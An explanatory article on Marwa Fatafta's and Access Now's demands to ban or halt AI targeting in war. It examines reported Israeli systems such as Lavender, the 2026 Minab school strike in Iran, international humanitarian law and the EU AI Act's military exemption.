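# Marwa Fatafta's calls for accountability and regulation of military AI

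## Who is Marwa Fatafta, and what does she want stopped?

Marwa Fatafta is a Palestinian writer and policy analyst who directs policy and advocacy for the Middle East and North Africa at Access Now, an international digital rights organisation. Much of her recent work concerns armies' use of artificial intelligence to help choose whom and what to attack. She wants companies to stop selling AI for that purpose, armies to stop using it, and both to answer for the harm it has caused. Her main example is Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. She calls the war a genocide. Israel denies this, and its military, the IDF, told the Guardian in 2024 that it strikes only military targets and follows international law.

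Fatafta comes from a village near Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, and lives in Berlin. According to her Global Voices biography, she was a communications manager at the British Consulate General in Jerusalem, and she later advised the anti-corruption group Transparency International on the Middle East. She is also a policy analyst at Al-Shabaka, a network of Palestinian policy researchers, where much of her earlier writing dealt with the failings of Palestinian political leadership. Weapons are a small part of her job. Her staff page at Access Now lists work on internet shutdowns, Amazon's plans for data centres in Saudi Arabia and Meta's rules on the Arabic word for martyr. On a 2025 panel that the podcast Computer Says Maybe recorded in Mexico City, she said that the "digital occupation of Palestine" had brought her into the field. By this she means surveillance above all, and she treats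 AI targeting as the latest use for data that Israel had been collecting on Palestinians for years. Whatever technology Israel uses in Gaza "will not stay there", she told Branca in an interview for the Italian newspaper il manifesto.

### The terms

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war, governs how parties to a war may fight. Three of its duties come up often in this debate. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality means avoiding civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution means taking feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians.

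The kill chain is the series of military steps from finding and identifying a target to striking it. Militaries can use software at different steps. An AI decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations to military decision-makers. A target-generation system is a decision-support system that proposes people or buildings to attack. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners and many governments want meaningful human control over all of these systems, which requires people to make informed judgements about the use of force, with enough time to change the outcome.

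Much of the software is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, as do cloud computing and the large language models behind chatbots. The UN Guiding Principles, a non-binding 2011 standard on the human rights duties of states and responsibilities of companies, apply to its makers.

### What the Israeli systems reportedly do

Fatafta usually cites Lavender, The Gospel and Where's Daddy as examples. Human Rights Watch (2024) reconstructed how they work from Israeli officials' statements, officers' publications, media reports and interviews. The Gospel processes surveillance data and produces lists of buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender uses machine learning to score residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly set the score above which a person becomes a target. Where's Daddy tracks mobile phones and alerts operators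 when a person the military has marked enters a particular place, often the family home.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. Articles on the Israeli military's website from 2020 and 2023 describe a tool closely resembling The Gospel, and the 2023 article names it. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with the function of Where's Daddy, but did not confirm further technical details. The most damaging account of Lavender came from unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024. In the passage Longreads (2024) excerpted, one officer describes spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' accounts.

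The IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one, and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology, but could not document when, where or how heavily the military relies on any of these systems. In every published account, a person still approves the strike. That makes them decision-support systems, which is how a post from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy West Point, classifies Lavender and Where's Daddy.

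### Ban, regulate or halt

Fatafta's demands have changed in form from one text to the next, partly because she has not always been speaking for herself. The broadest version is in *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence*, which Access Now published on 9 May 2024 and lists on her staff page. *Stop Killer AI* (2024), a text by the group Visualizing Palestine published in Dissident Voice, credits the article to her and Daniel Leufer (whose surname it misspells), Access Now's policy lead on emerging technologies.

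On behalf of Access Now, Fatafta and Leufer call on all governments to ban AI target generation, predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance (identifying people in bulk by their faces or bodies). They include policing because they see Lavender as the extreme case of predictive policing. Police software predicts from data who might commit a crime, and Lavender predicts who might be a militant, so in both cases a person can fall under suspicion for resembling somebody else. They consider what follows if such a system malfunctions and if it works as intended, and write that there is no ethical or humane way to use Lavender or Where's Daddy because both rest on dehumanising people. By that reasoning, the ban should cover Lavender even if it were perfectly accurate.

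The policy brief that Fatafta published under her own name with Al-Shabaka in October 2025 is milder on this point. In it, she calls for "binding regulation of military AI", along with transparency about the money and research behind Israel's military technology, divestment, sanctions and lawsuits against companies. She wants binding rules because, in her account, companies routinely discard voluntary ones. States are still debating norms for autonomous weapons, and language models and cloud services face even less regulation when armies use them. Some AI laws also exempt AI used for military, defence or national security purposes. She does not specify what the regulation should permit or forbid.

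The brief is not a retreat. It concerns the complicity of technology companies, a binding rule can be a prohibition, and within eight months Fatafta was again demanding a stop. Still, regulating something normally implies that some of it may continue, which the 2024 article had ruled out for target generation.

Access Now then wrote the *Joint statement on AI in warfare* with Amnesty International, according to Access Now's *Sign on form for statement on AI in warfare*. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* dates the statement's publication to 15 June 2026, with an update on 23 June. It was signed by 165 individuals and 137 organisations, including the Stop Killer Robots campaign, AlgorithmWatch and the World Council of Churches. More than fifty of the individuals list Google or Google DeepMind as their affiliation, and seven list OpenAI. Fatafta helped shape the text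 but is not listed as an individual signatory. Access Now signed as an organisation, so the wording is the coalition's and not hers alone.

The signatories call on companies to:

- turn down, or stop carrying out, contracts with armies and armed groups that commit "possible violations of international law";
- refrain from selling, transferring, servicing or exporting AI decision-support systems for kill chains and human targeting, including target generation and remote biometric surveillance;
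- refrain from selling or exporting AI decision-support systems for non-lethal purposes, including language models, for use in military decision-making, until genuine accountability, meaningful human control, oversight and transparency are possible.

They call on states to halt the use of AI tools in military targeting, and to disclose how they now use AI in hostilities.

The statement drops the 2024 article's reference to predictive policing and adds language models. In 2024 Fatafta and Leufer criticised Google, Amazon and Meta but addressed their demand only to governments, whereas three of the statement's five demands are for companies. The 2024 article called for a ban, which requires a law, while the statement calls for a halt, a change of conduct that a defence minister could order tomorrow and a successor could reverse just as quickly. None of the five demands is for a new statute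 or treaty.

### Two tiers, one with an exit

The coalition treats AI for targeting people differently from AI for other military decisions. Its demand on non-lethal systems is a moratorium because it applies only "until" the four conditions are possible, after which sales may resume. The signatories do not say who would judge whether the conditions are possible, or by what test.

Fatafta explained the reason for this tier in June 2026, when she and Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty, discussed the statement on Computer Says Maybe. Using translation as her example, she said Israel used Microsoft's Azure cloud and AI services to store, transcribe and translate a vast archive of intercepted Palestinian phone calls, which then fed its targeting systems. A company can sell transcription as an office tool, but it becomes part of the kill chain when a customer uses it for targeting, and the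 seller may not know. Fatafta had recounted on the 2025 panel that Microsoft found no evidence of harm in an internal review, but admitted that it could not see how customers use its technology on their own premises. If neither the vendor nor the public can tell how the software is being used, withholding it until they can is at least a coherent rule.

The boundary is harder to draw for tools that could help protect civilians. Human Rights Watch also examined an Israeli tool that uses phone locations to estimate how fully residents have evacuated each of 620 blocks in Gaza. Officers told journalists that the military used it to help decide what it could do in a given place and with which weapons. Human Rights Watch considers the data too inaccurate for this and warns that commanders could wrongly conclude that an area was empty. A better version built with AI would propose no targets, and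 its purpose would be close to the duty of precaution. But it would also be decision support for a kill chain, which on a literal reading puts it in the tier with no exit. The signatories do not discuss such cases.

The statement's list of demands sets no end point for the demand on targeting systems or the demand that states halt their use; neither is followed by an "until". But the supporting argument is limited to present technology. The signatories write that "currently" no technical or procedural fix can prevent the consequences, and that "at present" meaningful human control of these technologies is not possible "in their current form". Someone who accepted the demands for those reasons alone would have to reconsider them if a better system were developed.

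Other reasons in the same text have no time limit. The signatories write that armies "arguably cannot" respect the principles of IHL at such speed and scale, and that the decision to kill must never come down to purely accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation. That rule still leaves some room for AI recommendations, since an officer who gathers independent evidence before deciding does more than accept or reject. So the first tier is best read as a stop with no end date, which the coalition defends partly on grounds that could expire. The signatories may have hedged in order to reach agreement. Mahmoudi joked on the podcast that Leufer, who had seen the text through to completion, now had an unprecedented overview of the policy positions of just about every human rights organisation and how they conflict.

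Fatafta does not hedge in this way when she speaks for herself. Mahmoudi told the host that no meaningful fixes exist "right now", but Fatafta said that AI in the kill chain accelerates and escalates violence by design, so neither a human in the loop nor better surveillance data could make the targeting lawful. She said that selling AI to identify and track people for killing "should not happen full stop". This is also the position of the 2024 article, and it is firmer than that of some of her colleagues. In Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, the press release for the statement, Fatafta tells states to halt the use of these systems before AI-enabled atrocities become normal. Giulio Coppi, the organisation's senior humanitarian officer, says in the same release that military AI should be designed to prevent and mitigate risks to civilians "or not be developed at all", which would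 permit a system that met this standard.

### Where she goes further than the text

Fatafta and the coalition differ most on contracts. Summarising the demands on the podcast, she said that companies should not enter into contracts with militaries or armed groups "full stop". The signatories oppose contracts only with forces that commit possible violations of international law. Her wording would therefore rule out some contracts that theirs allows, such as an AI company supplying payroll software to an army with no record of such violations.

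The reason she gave supports the broader rule, although she was speaking off the cuff and may have been summarizing loosely. She argued that once a government applies real pressure, a company can do very little to prevent abuse by its client, "especially" when the client has an established record of violations. On this view, a company loses control under any military contract, and a client's bad record makes the problem worse. In practice the two positions may be closer than they look, because few armies at war would be free of "possible violations."

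Later in the same conversation she seemed to soften her position. If a technology company wants to become an arms dealer, she said, "so be it", as long as it is open about this and governments then apply export controls. Taken literally, this contradicts "full stop". But the host had moved on from that statement to ask what better rules would look like, and Fatafta called labelling and controls basic steps that she had little faith governments would apply properly. Her remark makes most sense as a fallback for a world in which companies sell to armies anyway. Still, her position includes both a ban and a plan for regulating the trade that the ban would end.

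### Why decision support, and not only autonomous weapons

Fatafta said a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic prompted the statement. Anthropic had declared that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and some people celebrated the company as the good side. Fatafta objected that fully autonomous weapons are the wrong place to draw the line, and she said most governments draw it there too. In November 2026, the treaty that campaigners were urging on states was still about autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

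Fatafta's case for extending restrictions beyond autonomous weapons starts with systems already used in Gaza. The 2024 article opens with the complaint that people who hear of AI warfare imagine "killer robots" on the loose rather than these much more mundane systems. A rule limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender, The Gospel or Where's Daddy, because a soldier approves each strike. It would also miss the transcription software used earlier in the process.

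The other half of the argument is that the soldier's approval may be a very weak safeguard. Wanda Muñoz, a Mexican human rights consultant who works on rules for military AI, made this point on the 2025 panel with Fatafta. Armies can say that a decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon because a person makes the decision, but someone with 20 seconds cannot check whether an attack complies with IHL and just pushes the button. If so, the formal distinction between the two kinds of system makes little difference to the people attacked.

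The IDF relies on that distinction when it calls its information systems merely tools for analysts. If the officer's account is right, the 20 seconds were the military's choice, since nothing in the software prevented it from giving reviewers an hour and the raw intelligence. Fatafta answers that an army adopts these systems for their speed and would have little use for them if every recommendation took an hour to check.

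## Why does she say AI targeting cannot be made to comply with the laws of war?

Fatafta says that neither a human in the loop nor better data could make AI targeting lawful. She only sketched her reasons on Computer Says Maybe, but fuller versions are in her 2024 article with Leufer for Access Now and in the coalition's 2026 statement. The complaints in both texts closely match the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, though neither text goes through them one by one. Armies feed the software flawed data and proxies (measurable traits that stand in for what they want to know), which threatens distinction. They decide in bulk how many civilian deaths to accept, which threatens proportionality. They approve attacks too quickly to check them, which threatens precaution.

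Most of the evidence comes from six unnamed intelligence officers in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) who were directly involved with AI targeting during the war. An analyst wrote in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, that outsiders cannot fully verify the officers' accounts without access to the IDF's systems.

### Distinction: who counts as a militant

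Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 by finding traits that known militants share in surveillance data and looking for the same traits in everyone else. Human Rights Watch believes it uses "positive unlabeled learning", in which the training data contain some suspected militants and many people whose status nobody has confirmed.

A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 suggests what the traits might be, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and often changing address. Civilians fleeing bombs also change phones and addresses. Under IHL, attackers must presume a person is a civilian, and Human Rights Watch objects that a suspicion score creates the opposite presumption.

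The officers described mistakes of this kind, saying that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who happened to share a militant's name. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers, which made it more likely to flag people who communicate as civilians do. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

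B. also said that on days when targets ran short, officers attacked people with lower scores. In effect, who counted as a militant depended partly on how many targets commanders wanted that day. This is some of the strongest evidence for Fatafta's argument, though people, not the AI, lowered the threshold.

### What the 10% error rate measured

B. said the system generated 37,000 potential human targets at its peak. The officers put its error rate at about 10%, which would mean it wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 26 officers.

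The 10% comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The figure is therefore the share of flagged people whom the staff considered mistakes, not the share of Gaza's civilians whom the system flagged or the share of militants it missed.

The 10% figure is only a rough estimate of wrong flags. If the sample was 300 people, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong flags among 37,000. The rate would also change whenever officers moved the threshold. +972 describes the test both as measuring affiliation with Hamas and as measuring membership of its military wing. The difference matters because a clerk in the Hamas government is affiliated with Hamas but is normally a civilian under IHL. If the staff counted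 such people as correct results, the legally relevant error rate was higher than 10%.

A flag also did not always lead to an attack. The military still had to locate the person, usually at home, and the strike had to fall within the limit on civilian deaths. The officers disagree about how many flags led to attacks. One said that the military eventually entered everyone Lavender had marked, tens of thousands of people, into its tracking systems. Another said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the others' statement that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. The legal analysis published by the Lieber Institute is right to say only that thousands of civilians "may have been misidentified". The number of deaths from such errors could be well below 3,700, since the army did not attack everyone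 on the list, or well above it, since a bomb dropped on a home also kills the family.

### Proportionality by quota

Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior militant Lavender marked. B. recalled the limit falling to five and then rising again. The army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against the Islamic State, said in 2021 that the usual figure for a low-level commander had been zero.

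A fixed ceiling is compatible with proportionality if commanders still weigh each strike beneath it. The officers said nobody did this for strikes on junior militants. The IDF, however, told the Guardian that its procedures require it to assess each target individually and that it does not assess them by category.

If the officers are right, this was probably unlawful, but the software's part in it was indirect. People chose the quotas, and an army could apply the same ones to targets that analysts had found by hand. AI contributed by producing so many names that assessing each case would have slowed the bombing. Software also estimated how many civilians were in each house, and the officers called its estimates inaccurate. Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. The data seemed to be for monitoring evacuations and predicting civilian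 harm, and its population figures matched a ten-year-old census. A commander who receives the wrong number of residents will misjudge proportionality even with good intentions.

### Precaution and self-made time pressure

Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, and soldiers under fire may have seconds to decide. But +972's sources described bombing suspected junior militants in their homes at night, when the men were not fighting. One officer who defended the practice said that verifying a junior target was not worth the manpower. Sometimes the bomb fell when the man was not there, because nobody had checked in real time.

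Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that chooses a fast method of attack cannot use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping checks. Fatafta needs this legal argument because, if it holds, an army cannot justify the 20-second review unless something other than its own targeting process made it necessary.

### Harm from a system that works

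Fatafta and Leufer argue that Israel's systems do harm even when "working just as intended". They cite reported pressure on soldiers to produce more targets and the use of unguided bombs against junior militants in their homes.

The officers' accounts show how Lavender could add to the killing even when it flagged someone correctly. In earlier wars, analysts went through a long process to confirm that someone was a senior commander before the army would bomb his home. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target and used Lavender to find tens of thousands of names, which analysts could not have done by the old method. One officer called the lowest-ranking members "garbage targets" and was surprised to be asked to bomb a house for one. Sylvia (2025) concludes from the available information that the IDF uses AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than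 refine it.

This is a serious moral objection, but it does not establish a breach of IHL. An attacker may lawfully target members of an armed group's military wing, even at home, if it respects proportionality and takes precautions. Fatafta and Leufer rest this part of their case on human rights and dignity, which can justify a ban on conduct that IHL allows. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The officer added that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier", which is close to what Fatafta and Leufer fear.

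### Iran, and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to a joint statement published by Access Now, they struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. We can't infer from that average how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams can work at once and planners can prepare targets long before a war. The figure also covers both countries and every kind of target, however they chose it. The signatories acknowledge that much about AI's precise role is unclear.

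AI certainly played a large role in the war on Iran. Klare reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a data-fusion program, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Accounts conflict about what Claude, the Anthropic language model connected to Maven, did. Earlier reports summarised by The Decoder said it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but a source close to Anthropic said it did not draw up target lists, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*.

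On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. People soon blamed Claude. The host of Computer Says Maybe later called this "wild speculation", and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive part.

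On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible for the school strike. According to Futurism's summary of that report, officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and investigators were still checking whether AI had contributed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the site, but that reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt it was military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes there years earlier, but the note went unseen in poorly connected systems.

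In September, Bloomberg undercut the headline claim that only humans were to blame. It cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline overstates them. Relying too much on AI doesn't necessarily mean letting it choose the school, and none of these reports establishes that Maven or Claude did so.

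Whether the military used AI may not matter to the legal verdict. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Asser Institute's legal analysis, *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, also finds a clear breach of the duty to take precautions, without first settling whether AI was used. Both judgements would stand even if analysts had done all the work without AI.

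### Would a human check or better data help?

The Minab case supports half of Fatafta's claim. Human reviewers did not save the school, and a reviewer who sees only the same outdated file as the software is not an independent check. In its 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch says more generally that people tend to defer to a computer's output (automation bias), and that the screen may not show that the underlying data are poor.

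The other half is weaker, because better data, such as a current photograph or the analyst's note, might well have prevented the strike. Software that compares databases and warns of a mismatch would itself be an AI decision-support system if it used machine learning. The Decoder reports that the US military hopes AI will close such gaps.

In Gaza, too, better data would have removed some errors. For example, the IDF could have taken civil defence workers out of the training set. But no amount of data can settle how close to Hamas a person must be to count as a member, or how many bystanders' lives a target is worth. Collecting more data would also mean more of the surveillance Fatafta wants to end. She also doubts that Israel cares much about accuracy. On the podcast she cited the Guardian's reporting that Israel had used intercepted phone calls to justify killings after the fact.

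The officers' accounts suggest that human review failed because the army cut it back. Lavender had been only an auxiliary tool before the army approved automatic use of its lists, and B. said that officers did more checks at first. An hour's review for each of 37,000 people would take 200 analysts about 23 eight-hour days, which is a lot of work but possible. So Fatafta's "no way" is best read as a prediction that armies will not accept the delay, which may well be right, rather than as a claim about what the technology allows.

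### The case for lawful decision support

The IDF mostly disputes the facts. Besides calling Lavender a database, it told the Guardian that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and that the clear majority of munitions it uses in strikes are precision-guided. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. If analysts did follow those directives, Lavender was closer to a search tool than a kill list, and much of the case against its use in Gaza fails. But the IDF's account of its directives and the +972 sources' account of what analysts did could both be accurate.

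Defenders also see the software as an early step. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) summarises the view of the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the use of such tools "a very preliminary" part of targeting. This matters legally because IHL restricts attacks, and a list of names is not yet an attack. An army may follow up an informer's unreliable tip if it verifies the tip before bombing anyone, and the same reasoning could apply to a score from Lavender.

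Some go further and say that AI can spare civilians. The Israeli military said this of The Gospel in 2023, though critics called the system unproven at best, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). A post on Lawfare, a US national security law site, blames a recent mistaken strike on the Pentagon's "deeply flawed" process for selecting targets. It argues that the US military already has what it needs to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, but lacks the institutional commitment. That is a reasonable case for what AI could do, but the Israeli military's own assurance is weak evidence of what AI has done in Gaza.

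### Unlawful in itself, or only as used?

In June 2026, Human Rights Watch, which is not among the signatories of the joint statement, called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It also asked states to disclose at once what part AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states:

- keep unreliable data, and data gathered in breach of human rights, out of these systems;
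- ensure meaningful human control, at a speed and scale that users can cope with mentally;
- ensure that people make informed, deliberate decisions about the use of force, so that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice;
- require systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and are open about their uses and effects.

These conditions imply that lawful use is conceivable. In its 2024 analysis, the organisation likewise concluded that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they harmed civilians by acting on Lavender's or The Gospel's output without sufficient scrutiny or additional information. If the officers told the truth, Israeli forces did this many times. Their accounts are strong evidence that Israel used Lavender unlawfully, but they do not show that nobody could use such a system lawfully.

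The best reply for Fatafta's side is that engineers can only partly test systems that learn from data, and results from one war may not apply to another. Human Rights Watch argues in its 2026 briefing that attackers must be able to anticipate the effects of the methods they use, because otherwise they cannot limit those effects as IHL requires. If an army does not know how its software will behave, an attack based on its output is unlawful even when the person killed turns out to be a militant. The IDF did run a kind of test, but during a war and on several hundred names, and officers later moved the threshold.

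This argument applies well beyond Gaza and does not depend on proving that an army wanted to kill civilians. It applies when an attack is based on the software's output, but much less when analysts build their own case from separate evidence. It would also weaken if testing improved, so it supports a moratorium better than it supports Fatafta's "full stop".

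## Which rules leave military AI out, and what does Access Now want changed?

IHL binds an army whatever software it uses, but it has no rules on how a company must test or document that software before selling it. AI laws do have such rules, but the main European ones exclude warfare. In her 2025 brief for Al-Shabaka, Fatafta calls the result a "regulatory vacuum". In it, she criticises the Council of Europe's AI treaty and mentions the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but does not discuss the EU's AI Act. Access Now endorsed amendments to the Act in 2022, while it was still a draft.

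### What the EU AI Act excludes

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, works much like a product-safety law. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. Its national-security exemption, Article 2(3), excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as somebody sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to the text in Holistic AI's *Article 2*, this applies whatever type of entity is involved, so a private contractor is as exempt as a defence ministry. The article also excludes systems that are not on the EU market if people in the EU use only their output, and only for these purposes. A European army could therefore act on target lists from software running in the United States without the Act applying.

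The word "exclusively" matters mainly to sellers. A company that sells a system only to armies doesn't have to make it comply with the Act, but one that also sells it to civilian customers does. The phrase "in so far" matters to armies, because their military use stays exempt even when the product does not. Recital 24, part of the explanatory text that helps courts interpret the Act, supports this reading. According to the version that the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, an army should remain free to use a product for military purposes even if the product falls under the Act. The same applies when an army later adopts a system that a company sold for civilian or police work.

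The EU AI Act does not apply to face recognition software that a company builds for the army and sells to nobody else. If the company also sells the software to a police force, the product has to meet the Act's requirements, as Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the duties on high-risk uses of this kind. The army then gets a product that meets civilian standards, but the Act does not limit how the army uses it. The army could lower the match threshold until the software flagged a third of passers-by, and bomb people on that basis, without breaching the Act, though it would certainly breach international humanitarian law. If the army lent its own version to the police to watch a demonstration, the Act would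 apply to that use.

The EU's AI Act complicates Fatafta's claim that language models and cloud services are even less regulated than autonomous weapons. A company that sells a language model to both offices and armies has more duties under the Act than one that makes software only for armies. But those duties concern the product, and none of them governs an officer who uses the model to help choose a target, which is what worries her.

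The EU amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment changed what Article 2 says about products that other EU safety laws already cover. It did not change the military exclusion, which has the same wording as in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a reproduction of the 2024 text.

Deleting the exemption would not bring Lavender under the Act. The Act would still cover only systems that companies put on the EU market, users in the EU, and foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. An Israeli army unit that uses its own software to choose targets in Gaza meets none of these conditions. The exemption matters for European armies and their suppliers, and for surveillance inside Europe, which was the main concern of the groups that opposed it.

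### What the 2022 proposals would have changed

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a group that works on the legal protection of civil society, published its proposals on 23 March 2022. Access Now and six other organisations endorsed them. The European Commission's original draft had excluded only AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, then proposed under Slovenia's presidency to exclude AI for national security purposes too.

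ECNL's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* would have treated the two exclusions differently. The groups opposed a blanket exemption for national security. They wanted governments to have to show that each exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate, and they wanted EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, to keep applying. They warned that a government could otherwise revive a banned system, such as real-time biometric identification in public places, by relabelling it as national security. They also thought it impossible to say in advance that a technology was only for national security. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, was nominally for national security, but police forces also used it and governments abused it to spy on journalists and dissidents, according to ECNL's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022).

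On military AI, the groups asked for much less. They complained that the EU treaties never define "military purposes" and proposed a narrower phrase, "operations having military or defence implications", for operations by military forces under the EU's common foreign and security policy. They wanted to know, for instance, whether the Act would apply to soldiers who used face and emotion recognition on a peacekeeping mission. Their own wording may not resolve this, since peacekeeping by soldiers is plausibly an operation with military implications. Read literally, the new phrase might also have brought purely national military operations under the Act, because they fall outside the common policy. But that was probably not the aim, since the recital the groups proposed still justified the exclusion by citing member states' own defence policies.

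The same recital makes it hard to describe the proposals as an attempt to regulate AI warfare. The Council had written that public international law was the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The groups kept that phrase, named IHL and human rights law, and added that EU and national defence activities must fully comply with them. So in 2022 Access Now endorsed a text that left the regulation of AI killing in war to international law. In its summary, ECNL goes further and says that the Act's safeguards should also apply to systems that "can potentially be used" for military purposes. But the amendments would have done this mainly for dual-use products, which the final Act also covers.

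The groups did not get the national security rules they wanted. The final exemption covers national security in full, adds "defence", and applies to private companies as well as public bodies. Vogiatzoglou says ECNL was among the organisations that heavily criticised the result. Critics fear that governments will stretch the exemption beyond real national security, for example to manage borders.

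Access Now's later demands on targeting go much further than its 2022 proposals, which include nothing like the ban in its 2024 article or the halt in the 2026 joint statement. The organisation may not have changed its mind, since campaigners amending a draft law ask for what lawmakers might accept, and the EU's market rules were an unlikely place to ban a weapon. But the 2022 proposals offer little evidence that Access Now has always sought a ban.

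### Who has the right to regulate it?

Governments have two arguments for the exemption, both found in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*. The first is that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states alone. The second is that military activity is already subject to international law, which is therefore better suited to regulating it. This division is reasonable up to a point, because people who write standards for the single market know little about choosing targets, and international humanitarian law has rules on civilian harm that the Act lacks.

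But IHL mostly governs commanders when they attack, while the Act mostly governs companies that sell software, usually long before anyone uses it. Both could apply to the same product without conflict. ECNL argued similarly in 2022 that the Act was meant only to set basic rules for the market, not to regulate national security policy. It added that excluding some sectors risked putting unreliable systems into "extremely sensitive, high-stakes contexts".

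The critics also rely on *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on laws that made telecoms companies keep data on their customers. The court held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment as exempting only purely governmental activity, so EU law still applies when a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. The AI Act makes no such distinction, so she argues that it may conflict with the court's case law, which would override it.

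That argument is fairly strong for surveillance, where the state often needs phone companies or internet providers to hand over data. It is weaker for weapons, because an army that buys targeting software is a customer and imposes no duty on the seller. A ruling that states must obey the EU laws that apply to them also would not clearly oblige the EU to extend every new law to national security, so even a complete victory in court might leave military AI outside the Act.

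Even a win might not achieve much for Fatafta's purposes, because software could meet all the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness, transparency and security and still produce thousands of targets a day. Vogiatzoglou describes these requirements as very basic, with numerous exceptions for the police.

The boundary between police work and national security causes more trouble inside Europe. The court's definition of national security includes preventing terrorism, which is also police work. The court said a threat to national security is more serious and specific than the general, permanent risk of crime and unrest. A judge may be able to apply that test to a particular emergency, but a company cannot apply it when it puts a product on the market, because it does not know who its customer will be looking for next year. ECNL made the same point about developers, who will not build one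 system to investigate drug gangs and another for bomb threats.

Vogiatzoglou thinks the exemption may matter less in practice than these arguments imply. A company selling to both police and intelligence agencies would have to build a compliant version and an exempt one, which might not be profitable. Data protection law would also still apply to many exempt systems, such as those using data from an internet provider. She suggests that the exemption might be more of a "power play" than a rule anyone uses. That is plausible for face recognition, which has many civilian buyers, but much less so for target-generation systems, whose only customers are armed forces.

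### The Council of Europe's treaty

Countries outside Europe can join the 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Israel signed the treaty, which Fatafta calls the most illustrative example of the gap between AI rules and AI warfare. In her brief, she points out that Israel signed while credible reports were emerging about AI targeting in Gaza, and that the treaty contains "numerous caveats that limit its effectiveness".

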